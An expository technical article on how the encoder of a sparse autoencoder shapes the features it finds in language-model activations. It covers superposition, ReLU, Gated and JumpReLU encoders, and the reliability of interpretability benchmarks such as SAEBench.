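# How the encoder of a sparse autoencoder affects the features it finds

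## What does the encoder of a sparse autoencoder do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. Its encoder takes in a vector of activity and computes which of a long list of learned directions are present in it, and how strongly. Its decoder adds those directions back together to approximate the original vector. For example, one direction that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to sycophantic praise, such as "a generous and gracious man". SAEs have become the standard tool for this work (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*). *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces their spread from small research models in 2023 to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 in 2024.

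### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it produces a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers are the layer's activations, and later layers compute from them. Activations are hard to interpret one neuron, or one entry of the vector, at a time, because neurons in real networks seldom respond to only one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the ideal case, an image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

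The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. Each feature then has a direction in the activation space instead of its own neuron, and the directions overlap. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) uses this geometric result.

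Features in superposition combine by addition. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the network's activations for a picture containing both. Adding the raw pixels gave no such match.

Because the directions overlap, an active feature produces a faint false reading along every direction that is not at right angles to its own. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* need a nonlinear step to filter out this interference. Overlap is worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that if many were active at once, interference would cancel the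 gain.

### The parts of the autoencoder

The purpose of an SAE is to undo superposition. For an activation vector x with n entries, it computes

z = f(x)

x̂ = Dz + b

The function f is the encoder, D is a matrix with n rows and m columns, and b is a fixed offset. The columns of D are called atoms. Together they form the dictionary, which usually has many more atoms than the activation has dimensions. The vector z is the sparse code. It has m entries, one for each atom, and nearly all of them are zero. Each entry is called a latent. Researchers hope that a latent stands for a feature of the model, but this has to be tested for each latent, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

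Most encoders have a form that Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, describe as near-linear:

f(x) = σ(W(x − b))

Here W is a learned matrix with one row per latent, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Bricken and colleagues used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. They also added a second learned offset inside the ReLU, where it acts as a separate threshold for each latent.

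A latent therefore has two directions. Its row in W determines which activations switch it on, and its column in D determines what it contributes to the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two to be the same because they thought the direction that detects a feature should also define it. This halved memory use and did not hurt performance on the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to, but it somewhat reduced performance on the activations of the feed-forward (MLP) layers. Bricken and colleagues, who worked on MLP activations, learned two separate matrices.

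Training adjusts W, D and the offsets together to minimize a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the latents, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ drives more latents to zero, which makes the code easier to interpret but the reconstruction less accurate. Researchers report the code's density as L0, the average number of active latents per input. They also hold the atoms at unit length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the atoms longer and the latents smaller, without changing the reconstruction. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

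### Inferring a code and learning a dictionary

An SAE does dictionary learning and inference at the same time. Dictionary learning is the search for a set of atoms that suits the whole dataset. Inference takes those atoms as given and determines which are active in a particular activation. The encoder performs inference, and the decoder contains the dictionary.

Inference is a problem even when the dictionary is perfect, because different codes can reconstruct the same activation. Suppose the dictionary has three atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is x = (0.6, 0.8). The codes (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) both reconstruct x exactly, as does any weighted average of the two. The sparsity penalty favors the first code, since it is λ for the first and 1.4λ for the second. Whether sparsity always singles out one code depends on the dictionary. Nelson and colleagues prove that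 there are dictionaries for which any sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately with different atoms active on some inputs. Two SAEs could therefore have identical atoms and still use different ones to represent the same activation.

The two jobs also affect each other during training. Gradient descent on the squared error moves each atom by an amount proportional to the latent's value times the residual, the part of x that the reconstruction missed, so an atom whose latent is zero does not move. If the encoder in the example above only multiplies the activation with each atom, it returns (0.6, 0.8, 1). The reconstruction is then (1.2, 1.6), which is twice x, so the residual points in the opposite direction from x. The update turns the first two atoms away from the third, although neither helped produce this input and all three were already correct. With the code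 (0, 0, 1), the residual would have been zero and the dictionary would not have changed.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that the dictionary determines which explanations are available, while the inferred codes shape the signal that updates the dictionary. Errors in inference can therefore spoil dictionary learning, and vice versa.

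This coupling makes it hard to tell which part is at fault when an SAE fails. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with known atoms. The learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, and running a slower, more careful inference procedure on the same atoms did not fix the result. They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. This is persuasive for the finished SAE, but the encoder could still be why the dictionary is bad, because the SAE learned those atoms from its own encoder's codes. Careful inference throughout training gave better dictionaries in small problems but also failed in large ones, so the experiments don't establish that the encoder is at fault.

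### Sparse coding

The inference problem is older than SAEs. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, posed it in 1996 for photographs of natural scenes. In current notation, and leaving out the offset, sparse coding asks for the code that solves

minimize over z: ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

for each input x separately. This is the SAE's loss with one difference: z is free to take any value, where an SAE can only use the codes that its encoder produces. Olshausen and Field tried three measures of sparseness, the absolute value among them, and got similar results with each.

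Their procedure computed the code and learned the dictionary in separate steps. For each image patch of 16 by 16 pixels, they held the dictionary fixed and adjusted the code until the objective changed by less than 1%. After every 100 patches, they took a gradient step on the 192 atoms. The dictionary became stable after about 4,000 such steps, or 400,000 patches. Its atoms were small oriented edge and bar patterns at various scales, much like the patterns to which simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond. A follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), examined dictionaries with more atoms than input dimensions. Because the atoms overlap, a sparse code uses only those needed to represent the input, and the relation between input and code is no longer purely linear.

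Researchers applied sparse coding to language well before SAEs. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Faruqui and co-workers used it on word vectors, then asked people to spot the word that did not belong in groups drawn from the vectors' entries. Accuracy rose from 57% with the original vectors to 71% with the sparse ones.

Nonlinear inference can recover features from far fewer dimensions than linear inference can. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish features that are linearly represented, meaning they add up, from features that are linearly accessible, meaning a linear map can read them out again. Suppose a model has a million features, of which 100 are active at a time. Leaving out constant factors, nonlinear sparse recovery needs an activation vector of about 920 dimensions, provided the feature directions are suitably random. Linear recovery with a small tolerated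 error needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000, which is ample for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery. An SAE encoder falls between linear and nonlinear recovery, since it is linear up to its final threshold.

### Amortized inference and the case for a simple encoder

Solving the sparse coding problem requires a separate optimization for every activation vector. An SAE instead uses amortized inference, which means that it learns one function, the encoder, during training and uses it to produce codes for all inputs. The encoder's code may be worse than the best one available for the same input and dictionary, a shortfall known as the amortization gap. The encoder also depends on its training data in a way that separate optimization does not. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues observe, it can learn any mapping that lowers the loss on that data, including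 one that exploits which features happen to occur together.

Speed was the main reason to accept this. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, because they thought a model trained on large and diverse text would need that much data to show all its features. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single A10G graphics processor codes roughly 1.8 million tokens per second with a trained encoder, against 13,000 with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks atoms one after another. At those rates, coding 8 billion vectors takes about an hour and a quarter with the encoder and a week with the pursuit. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the saving matters most when the dataset is large and the dictionary is far wider than the activation. An SAE is also light enough to train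 while the language model is still generating the activations, which Nelson and colleagues count among its chief advantages over classical dictionary learning.

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, the AI safety company Conjecture tested whether a single-layer autoencoder with an absolute-value penalty could recover known features from artificial activations. It could, although some of the company's researchers had not expected such a crude encoder to work.

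Bricken and colleagues also chose a simple encoder because they had found that several classical methods overfitted, and they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong". Finding the exact sparsest code is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does this efficiently in general, and a language model does not do it in a forward pass. A powerful procedure might therefore extract features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the model cannot recover. An SAE encoder, a linear map followed by a ReLU, closely resembles the model's own MLP layers and should have about the same power to recover features.

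O'Neill and colleagues find this too restrictive. They argue that a single-layer encoder is a poor match for a transformer's activations, which result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. This argument is stronger for deep models than for the one-layer model Bricken and colleagues studied, which had no later MLP to do further decoding. O'Neill and colleagues also report that a deeper encoder gave more interpretable features on GPT-2. However, their score measures how well a written description predicts where a latent fires, so a feature could score well even if the model never uses it. Settling the original worry requires changing the feature and observing the effect on the model's output.

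Encoders fall into two families. A one-pass encoder computes the code in a single feed-forward pass, usually with one linear map and a sparsifying function. An iterative encoder starts from a provisional code and improves it over several steps, using the part of the input that the code doesn't yet reconstruct. In 2010 Gregor and LeCun wrote a fixed number of steps of an iterative algorithm as the layers of a network and trained it, producing what is called an unrolled encoder. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) gives a form in which each layer multiplies the input by one matrix and the current code by another, adds the two products and applies a threshold. If the starting code is all zeros, the second product is zero in the first layer, so that layer has the same form as an ordinary one-pass SAE encoder.

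## How is an encoder's effect measured, and how far can the measures be trusted?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot check an encoder's code against a correct answer and rely on indirect measures. Some measure how much of the activation the reconstruction preserves, and others test whether individual latents match concepts that people have labelled. Researchers can compare an SAE's features with the true ones only on artificial data, which they build from features they choose.

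### Fidelity

The normalized squared error gives the reconstruction error as a fraction of the variation in the activations:

NMSE = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. Variance explained, or R², is 1 minus this fraction, so an SAE that always returned x̄ would score 0 and one with perfect reconstruction would score 1. Dividing by the mean of ‖x‖² instead gives a smaller error when x̄ is large, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare.

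Squared error treats every direction of the activation alike, although the model may depend heavily on some directions and ignore others. Substitution tests address this. The researcher runs the model on text, puts x̂ in place of x at one layer, lets the later layers finish, and looks at how the next-token predictions change. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turn it into a score called loss recovered:

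(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the cross-entropy of the unmodified model, H* the cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ the cross-entropy when the activation is set to zero. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, and 0 means that it raises the cross-entropy as much as zeroing the activation does.

Substitution KL compares the whole distribution over next tokens. If P is the original distribution and Q the one with the reconstruction, it is the sum over all tokens of P ln(P/Q), averaged over positions in the text. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "roof", and the text so far is "The cat sat on the". The original model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With the reconstruction in place, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The KL divergence is

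0.5 ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0 + 0.555 − 0.139 = 0.416

If the next word is "mat", the cross-entropy is 0.693 with either the original activation or the reconstruction, so loss recovered is 1, even though the model now gives "roof" a higher probability than "sofa". Over a long text, cross-entropy would reflect the error when one of the other words came up, but KL reflects it at every position. Karvonen and colleagues also compute a KL score, the fraction of the KL divergence caused by zeroing the activation that the reconstruction avoids. They put the two distributions in the opposite order, which doesn't change the result in this example but generally does.

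### Comparing at equal L0

An encoder that activates more latents has more atoms to fit the activation with, so its error tends to fall even if it is no better at choosing them. The number of active latents (L0) affects the other measures too. Karvonen and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved several tests of whether concepts are separated, while a lower one often helped automated interpretation. Comparing one encoder at an L0 of 40 with another at 80 therefore mixes the effect of the encoder with the effect of L0.

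They recommend training each design at several values of L0 between 20 and 200 and comparing the resulting curves, because the gap between designs depends on L0. At L0 below 100, the designs they tested differed clearly in reconstruction, but between 100 and 500 most were about equal.

Matching L0 is easy for an encoder that keeps the k largest latents, since the researcher sets k. With a sparsity penalty, the researcher sets the weight λ instead, and the L0 that a given λ produces varies from model to model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) adjust the penalty automatically during training, raising it when the running average of L0 is above the target and lowering it when the average is below.

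Even at equal L0, better reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE's features are more meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1. It could keep a separate atom for every activation and reconstruct them all perfectly, without revealing anything about how the model represents the text.

### Measures of the features

Sparse probing tests whether a known concept, such as the French language or the nursing profession, is concentrated in a few latents. The researcher averages each latent over the tokens of a text and finds the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept. The researcher then trains a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to detect the concept from those k latents alone. The score is its accuracy on new texts. With k = 1, a high score means that a single latent is enough to detect the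 concept accurately. SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and tunes the classifier more carefully.

RAVEL tests whether an intervention can change one fact without changing others. For example, the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. The researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", learns which latents to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris", decodes the altered code and lets the model continue. The cause score is the rate at which the targeted attribute changes as intended, the isolation score is the rate at which the other attributes stay the same, and the disentanglement score is their average. A method trained directly for this task reached 0.87, which serves as a practical ceiling.

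Feature absorption arises when one concept implies another. Every token that begins with "short" begins with S, so an SAE can save an active latent by letting a "short" latent carry the S information and leaving the "starts with S" latent off. The general latent then has arbitrary gaps. To measure this, Karvonen and colleagues train a linear probe for each first letter on the model's activations and treat its direction as the true one. A latent's contribution is its value times the dot product of its atom with that direction. The absorption score on a token is

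absorbing contribution / (absorbing contribution + main contribution)

where the main latents are those that sparse probing picks out for the letter, and the absorbing ones are other latents that make up for their shortfall. If the main latents contribute 1 and the others 3, the score is 0.75. The final figure is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly, with zero for tokens that show no absorption.

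Two further measures delete latents and watch what happens to a classifier. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, in which, say, every professor is male and every nurse female. It has learned to use gender as well as profession. The researcher zeroes the latents most associated with gender and tests the classifier on balanced data:

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

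The score is the accuracy gained through the deletion, divided by the gain needed to match a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If the deletion raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and that classifier reaches 90%, the score is 0.5. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier per class, such as one per profession, and zeroes the latents most relevant to one class. Its score is the drop in accuracy for that class's classifier minus the average drop for the others.

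Automated interpretation covers latents for which nobody has a label. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description of it. A second call to a language model gets only the description and a set of new passages, and predicts which of them activate the latent. In SAEBench the set has 14 passages, of which four activate the latent and ten are random, and the score is the accuracy of the predictions. A judge that always answered "no" would score about 71%. The F1 score avoids this problem. It combines precision P, the share of predicted activations that are real, with recall R, the share of real activations that the judge predicted:

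F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A judge that always answers "no" has zero recall and therefore an F1 of zero. Accuracy figures cannot be compared with F1 figures.

### Two benchmarks

SAEBench combines these tests with loss recovered and a test of unlearning, in which the researcher suppresses latents to remove dangerous biological knowledge and checks that other knowledge survives. It also includes more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, all with one-pass encoders. The SAEs have 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000. Karvonen and colleagues trained them on the same 500 million tokens, using the middle layers of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The main result was that better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably bring better scores on the other tests. The ground truth in SAEBench is a set of labels on text, such as professions, languages and first letters. These labels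 cover a small fraction of the concepts in a language model, and the model need not store each of them as a single feature.

SynthSAEBench has a much stronger ground truth, but its data is artificial. It contains 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. For each sample, a generator randomly picks which features fire, gives each a strength, and adds up their directions, weighted by strength. On average, 34 features fire per sample. Some features are common, but most are rare. The generator arranges 10,880 of the features in trees, where a feature can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Features with the same parent can't fire together, and the generator adds weaker correlations across all features. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real models also have more features than any SAE has latents.

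Two scores use the known features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs atoms with features one to one, choosing the pairing with the greatest total similarity, and averages over the pairs:

MCC = mean |w · d|

where w is an atom and d its feature, both of unit length. The second score pairs each latent with the feature closest to its atom and computes the F1 of the latent as a detector of that feature. MCC depends only on the dictionary, so it stays exactly the same if a researcher keeps the atoms and replaces the encoder. The firing F1 is the score that would show the difference.

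No SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained had a firing F1 above about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. A linear map can therefore read these features from the activations. But the SAEs had to find the features without labels and with too few latents, so the gap doesn't measure the encoder's effect alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement. Its data are built as sums of sparse linear features, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is weaker evidence, because real features may have structure that the generated data lack.

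### Random networks and random parts

An SAE can reconstruct a network's activations well even when the network has random weights and therefore no learned features to find. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two vision networks and on an untrained copy of one of them, using 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. Across 32 settings, reconstruction R² was 0.890 to 0.941 for BiomedParse, a biomedical network, and 0.649 to 0.841 for DINOv3, a general one. For the untrained copy of BiomedParse, it was 0.587 to 0.915.

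They then used the latents to classify anatomy and scored the results by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best SAEs on the trained networks reached about 0.82 and 0.85, while those on the untrained network reached only 0.606 to 0.651. R² therefore measures how closely an SAE reproduces the activations, whether or not they contain anything useful. The experiment doesn't show that the SAE lost information, because a random network's activations may support little classification to begin with. It also compares different networks, whereas a study of encoders would keep the network fixed.

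Descriptions of latents are also a weak safeguard. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs on randomly initialized language models often matched those on trained models in both automated interpretation and reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs on the trained model did only slightly better in automated interpretation, but much better in sparse probing and SCR.

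A different baseline keeps the trained model and randomizes part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with frozen random components came close to fully trained ones on sparse probing and RAVEL. SAEs with a frozen decoder of random directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the atoms are the model's own features.

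Two SAEs with similar scores may contain different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 1% to 10% of the usual 500 million activations with SAEs trained on all of them. Reconstruction was close to the full-data level early on, and most other scores rose and fell without a clear trend. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the full-data SAE. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents were shared after 5 million activations and 29% after 50 million.

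### The 2026 audit

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the measures in SAEBench with three tests. Absorption and unlearning were not among them.

To measure noise, Chanin scored one published SAE five times, changing only the random seed, so any variation came from the measure. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average score for sae-probes and for RAVEL disentanglement, 0.5% for automated interpretation, 4.4% for SCR with ten deleted latents, and 39% for TPP with ten. Results were broadly similar for three other SAEs, two of them on other language models.

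To test whether the measures track real quality, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the data of SynthSAEBench and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. He then correlated the SAEs' ranking on each measure with their ranking by MCC, where a correlation of 1 means identical order. For sparse probing with 16 latents, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the task, though almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, which therefore barely distinguished the SAEs. For TPP with ten latents, it was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, so with 500 the better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with ten, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features and their true activations, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The test did not include automated interpretation or RAVEL because they need real language.

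Chanin also followed four deliberately different SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. A sound measure should improve during training, and its gaps between SAEs should exceed its fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. TPP with 50 or more deleted latents fell during training for all four SAEs, and SCR with ten deleted latents fell for two of them. The ratio of the gaps between SAEs to the fluctuation between checkpoints was 14.2 for squared error, 10.4 for substitution KL, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, and only 1.8 for automated interpretation.

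Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP, and against reporting RAVEL's cause and isolation scores separately, but keeps the other measures. The case against TPP is strong because it failed on both real and artificial data. SCR with ten latents tracked quality on the standard artificial data, but on variants of those data its correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. The exact figures are unreliable because each variant had only five trained SAEs. Still, a measure that depends so much on its settings is a poor basis for choosing an encoder.

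In a side experiment, Chanin shuffled the atoms of a trained SAE, so that each latent still fired on the same inputs but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation stayed within the noise, because these metrics use only the encoder's output. The RAVEL disentanglement score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. SAEs with random decoders score well on RAVEL, but their encoders were trained alongside the random atoms and could adapt to them. RAVEL therefore appears to be more sensitive to a mismatch between encoder and decoder than to a meaningless dictionary.

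### The smallest difference that counts

Chanin uses the variation between repeated scores to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With one evaluation of each SAE, the required gap at 95% confidence is 3.93 times the measure's standard deviation. The table gives the results for the published Gemma-2-2B SAE, which had 65,000 latents.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable gap | Chanin's advice |
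|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 | use |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | use |
| Automated interpretation (accuracy) | 0.839 | 0.016 | use |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | use |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.075 | avoid |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | avoid |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | avoid |

For TPP, the gap would have to be larger than the score itself. Averaging three evaluations of each SAE reduces the required gap to about 2.3 standard deviations, and averaging five reduces it to about 1.5.

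These thresholds cover only the noise in scoring. Retraining the same design from a different random start gives a different SAE, which often affects the scores more. Chanin trained four close variants of one design three times each and measured how much of the variation in each score came from the variant, the random start and the checkpoint. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of 34 scores, a level that pure noise would reach less than once in a thousand times. The seven were four basic statistics (including squared error and variance explained), two versions of sae-probes, and RAVEL disentanglement. For sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% and the random start for 71%. The variant accounted for only 12% of the variation in substitution KL, but the three training runs ranked the four variants in nearly the same order, so this score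 may be more useful than that figure suggests.

The measures also agreed with one another only when the SAEs were very different. The average correlation between the measures' rankings was 0.44 for the four deliberately different SAEs and 0.08 for the four close variants. These averages are rough because there were so few SAEs, but they imply that the ranking of two similar encoders can depend on the choice of measure.

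Smaller differences between designs can be detected with artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAEs at each setting, and for most designs the spread in MCC and firing F1 was too small to see on their graphs. Each run took 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 processor. Repeated training on a language model takes much more compute, and many comparisons have only one run per design. In such a comparison, a lead of 0.01 in one-latent sparse probing is well within the scoring noise, even without counting variation from the random start.

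## How do the common one-pass encoders work, and what did each one gain?

Most one-pass encoders begin with the same linear step, which gives one number per latent:

u = W(x − b) + c

Here c is a vector of learned offsets, which some designs omit, and the entries of u are the pre-activations. The designs differ in the function that turns u into a sparse code and in how they train it. The table shows four such functions applied to a code with four latents, once for an input with strong pre-activations and once for an input with weak ones.

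| Function | Rule | (2.0, 0.9, 0.3, −1.5) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | set negative values to zero | (2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0) |
| Soft thresholding at 0.5 | subtract 0.5, then apply ReLU | (1.5, 0.4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 | set values up to 0.5 to zero, leave the rest | (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| TopK with k = 2 | keep the two largest values | (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.2, 0, 0) |

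Suppose the first input contains only the first two features, and the 0.3 is interference from them. ReLU keeps the 0.3. Soft thresholding, equivalent to a ReLU with its offsets lowered by 0.5, removes it but also subtracts 0.5 from the two real features. JumpReLU removes it and leaves the real features at full strength. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses this trade-off to explain why a separate threshold helps. TopK gives the same code as JumpReLU here, but it still activates two latents on the weak input.

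### ReLU and shrinkage

The ReLU encoder of Bricken and colleagues relies on the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents, to make the code sparse. This penalty is a substitute for the number of active latents, which gradient descent can't minimize directly because a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged. But the L1 penalty also depends on how large the latents are, so it causes shrinkage, a systematic underestimate of their values.

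A case with one atom shows the size of the effect. Let the activation, after subtracting b, be a times a unit-length atom d. The loss for a positive latent z is then

(a − z)² + λz

which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With a = 2 and λ = 1, the accurate value of 2 gives a loss of 2, while 1.5 gives 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. Training therefore favors the wrong value, and the error grows with λ. The lower value doesn't make the code any sparser, since the latent is active either way.

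*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) measured shrinkage with a ratio γ, which is 1 when reconstructions have the right length on average and below 1 when they are too short. For ReLU SAEs on both a one-layer language model and Pythia-2.8B, γ was below 1 and fell further as the penalty increased.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested for shrinkage another way in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They kept the decoder and the encoder's choice of active latents fixed, and adjusted only the nonzero values to minimize the squared error. In ReLU SAEs this raised the values on average. In TopK SAEs the adjustments were smaller and raised values about as much as they lowered them. The refit improved the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions for both designs,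 but closed only part of the gap between them. The ReLU SAEs must therefore have had another disadvantage, either in which latents they activated or in the dictionary they had learned.

### Gated encoders

A ReLU encoder uses one number for two jobs. Whether the number is positive determines if the latent is active, and its size determines how much of the atom to add. The L1 penalty is needed for the first job and harmful for the second. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues separated them:

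z = 1[W_g(x − b) + c_g > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_m(x − b) + c_m)

The first factor, the gate, is 1 for each latent that should be active and 0 for the others. The second factor estimates the magnitudes, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. To avoid doubling the size of the encoder, the two matrices share their row directions, with each row of W_m equal to the matching row of W_g times a learned positive scale s. The design needs only two more parameters per latent than a ReLU encoder.

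The gate is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and ordinary training cannot improve it. The loss therefore uses the gate's pre-activations u_g, before the step:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(u_g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_g‖²

The L1 penalty applies only to these gate values, not to the magnitudes that go into the code. The last term is an auxiliary loss, where x̂_g is the decoder's reconstruction from ReLU(u_g). This loss ensures that the gate responds to features that help reconstruct the input. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate values don't influence the atoms. When Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues let the auxiliary term update the decoder, performance fell.

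Running the decoder twice adds 50% to the compute of each training step, so the ReLU SAEs were given dictionaries 50% larger to keep the comparison fair. The comparison covered MLP, attention and residual-stream activations from Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and the one-layer model. At every site, Gated SAEs had higher loss recovered at the same L0, and at many sites they needed only half as many active latents to match a ReLU SAE. The Gated SAEs' γ was close to 1.

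Most of the Gated SAE's improvement came from better directions rather than from removing shrinkage. In a further test on the one-layer model, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues took a trained ReLU SAE, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This corrected the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement. Penalizing the magnitudes during training thus seems to harm the dictionary as well as the code, and rescaling the code afterwards cannot repair the dictionary.

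### JumpReLU

With shared directions, the gate and the magnitude of a latent are both increasing functions of the same number, so the gate amounts to a threshold on the magnitude. If u is the magnitude's pre-activation, the gate opens when u exceeds c_m − s·c_g. The JumpReLU encoder learns such a threshold θ directly for each latent:

z_i = u_i if u_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

The loss replaces the L1 penalty with the number of active latents:

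‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

This penalty does not depend on how large the latents are, so it causes no shrinkage. The difficulty is how to train the threshold. For any one input, moving θ_i slightly usually changes nothing, because u_i seldom lies between the old threshold and the new one. The gradient is therefore zero. Averaged over all inputs, however, the loss does change smoothly, since some inputs always have a pre-activation near the threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues derive the gradient of this average loss:

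(E[2θ_i d_i·(x − x̂) | u_i = θ_i] − λ) p_i(θ_i)

Here d_i is the atom, E[… | u_i = θ_i] is the average over inputs whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold, and p_i(θ_i) is the probability density of pre-activations there. Raising the threshold switches the latent off for these inputs. The first term is the resulting increase in reconstruction error, and λ is the decrease in the penalty. Gradient descent lowers the threshold if the error would increase by more than λ, and raises it if the error would increase by less.

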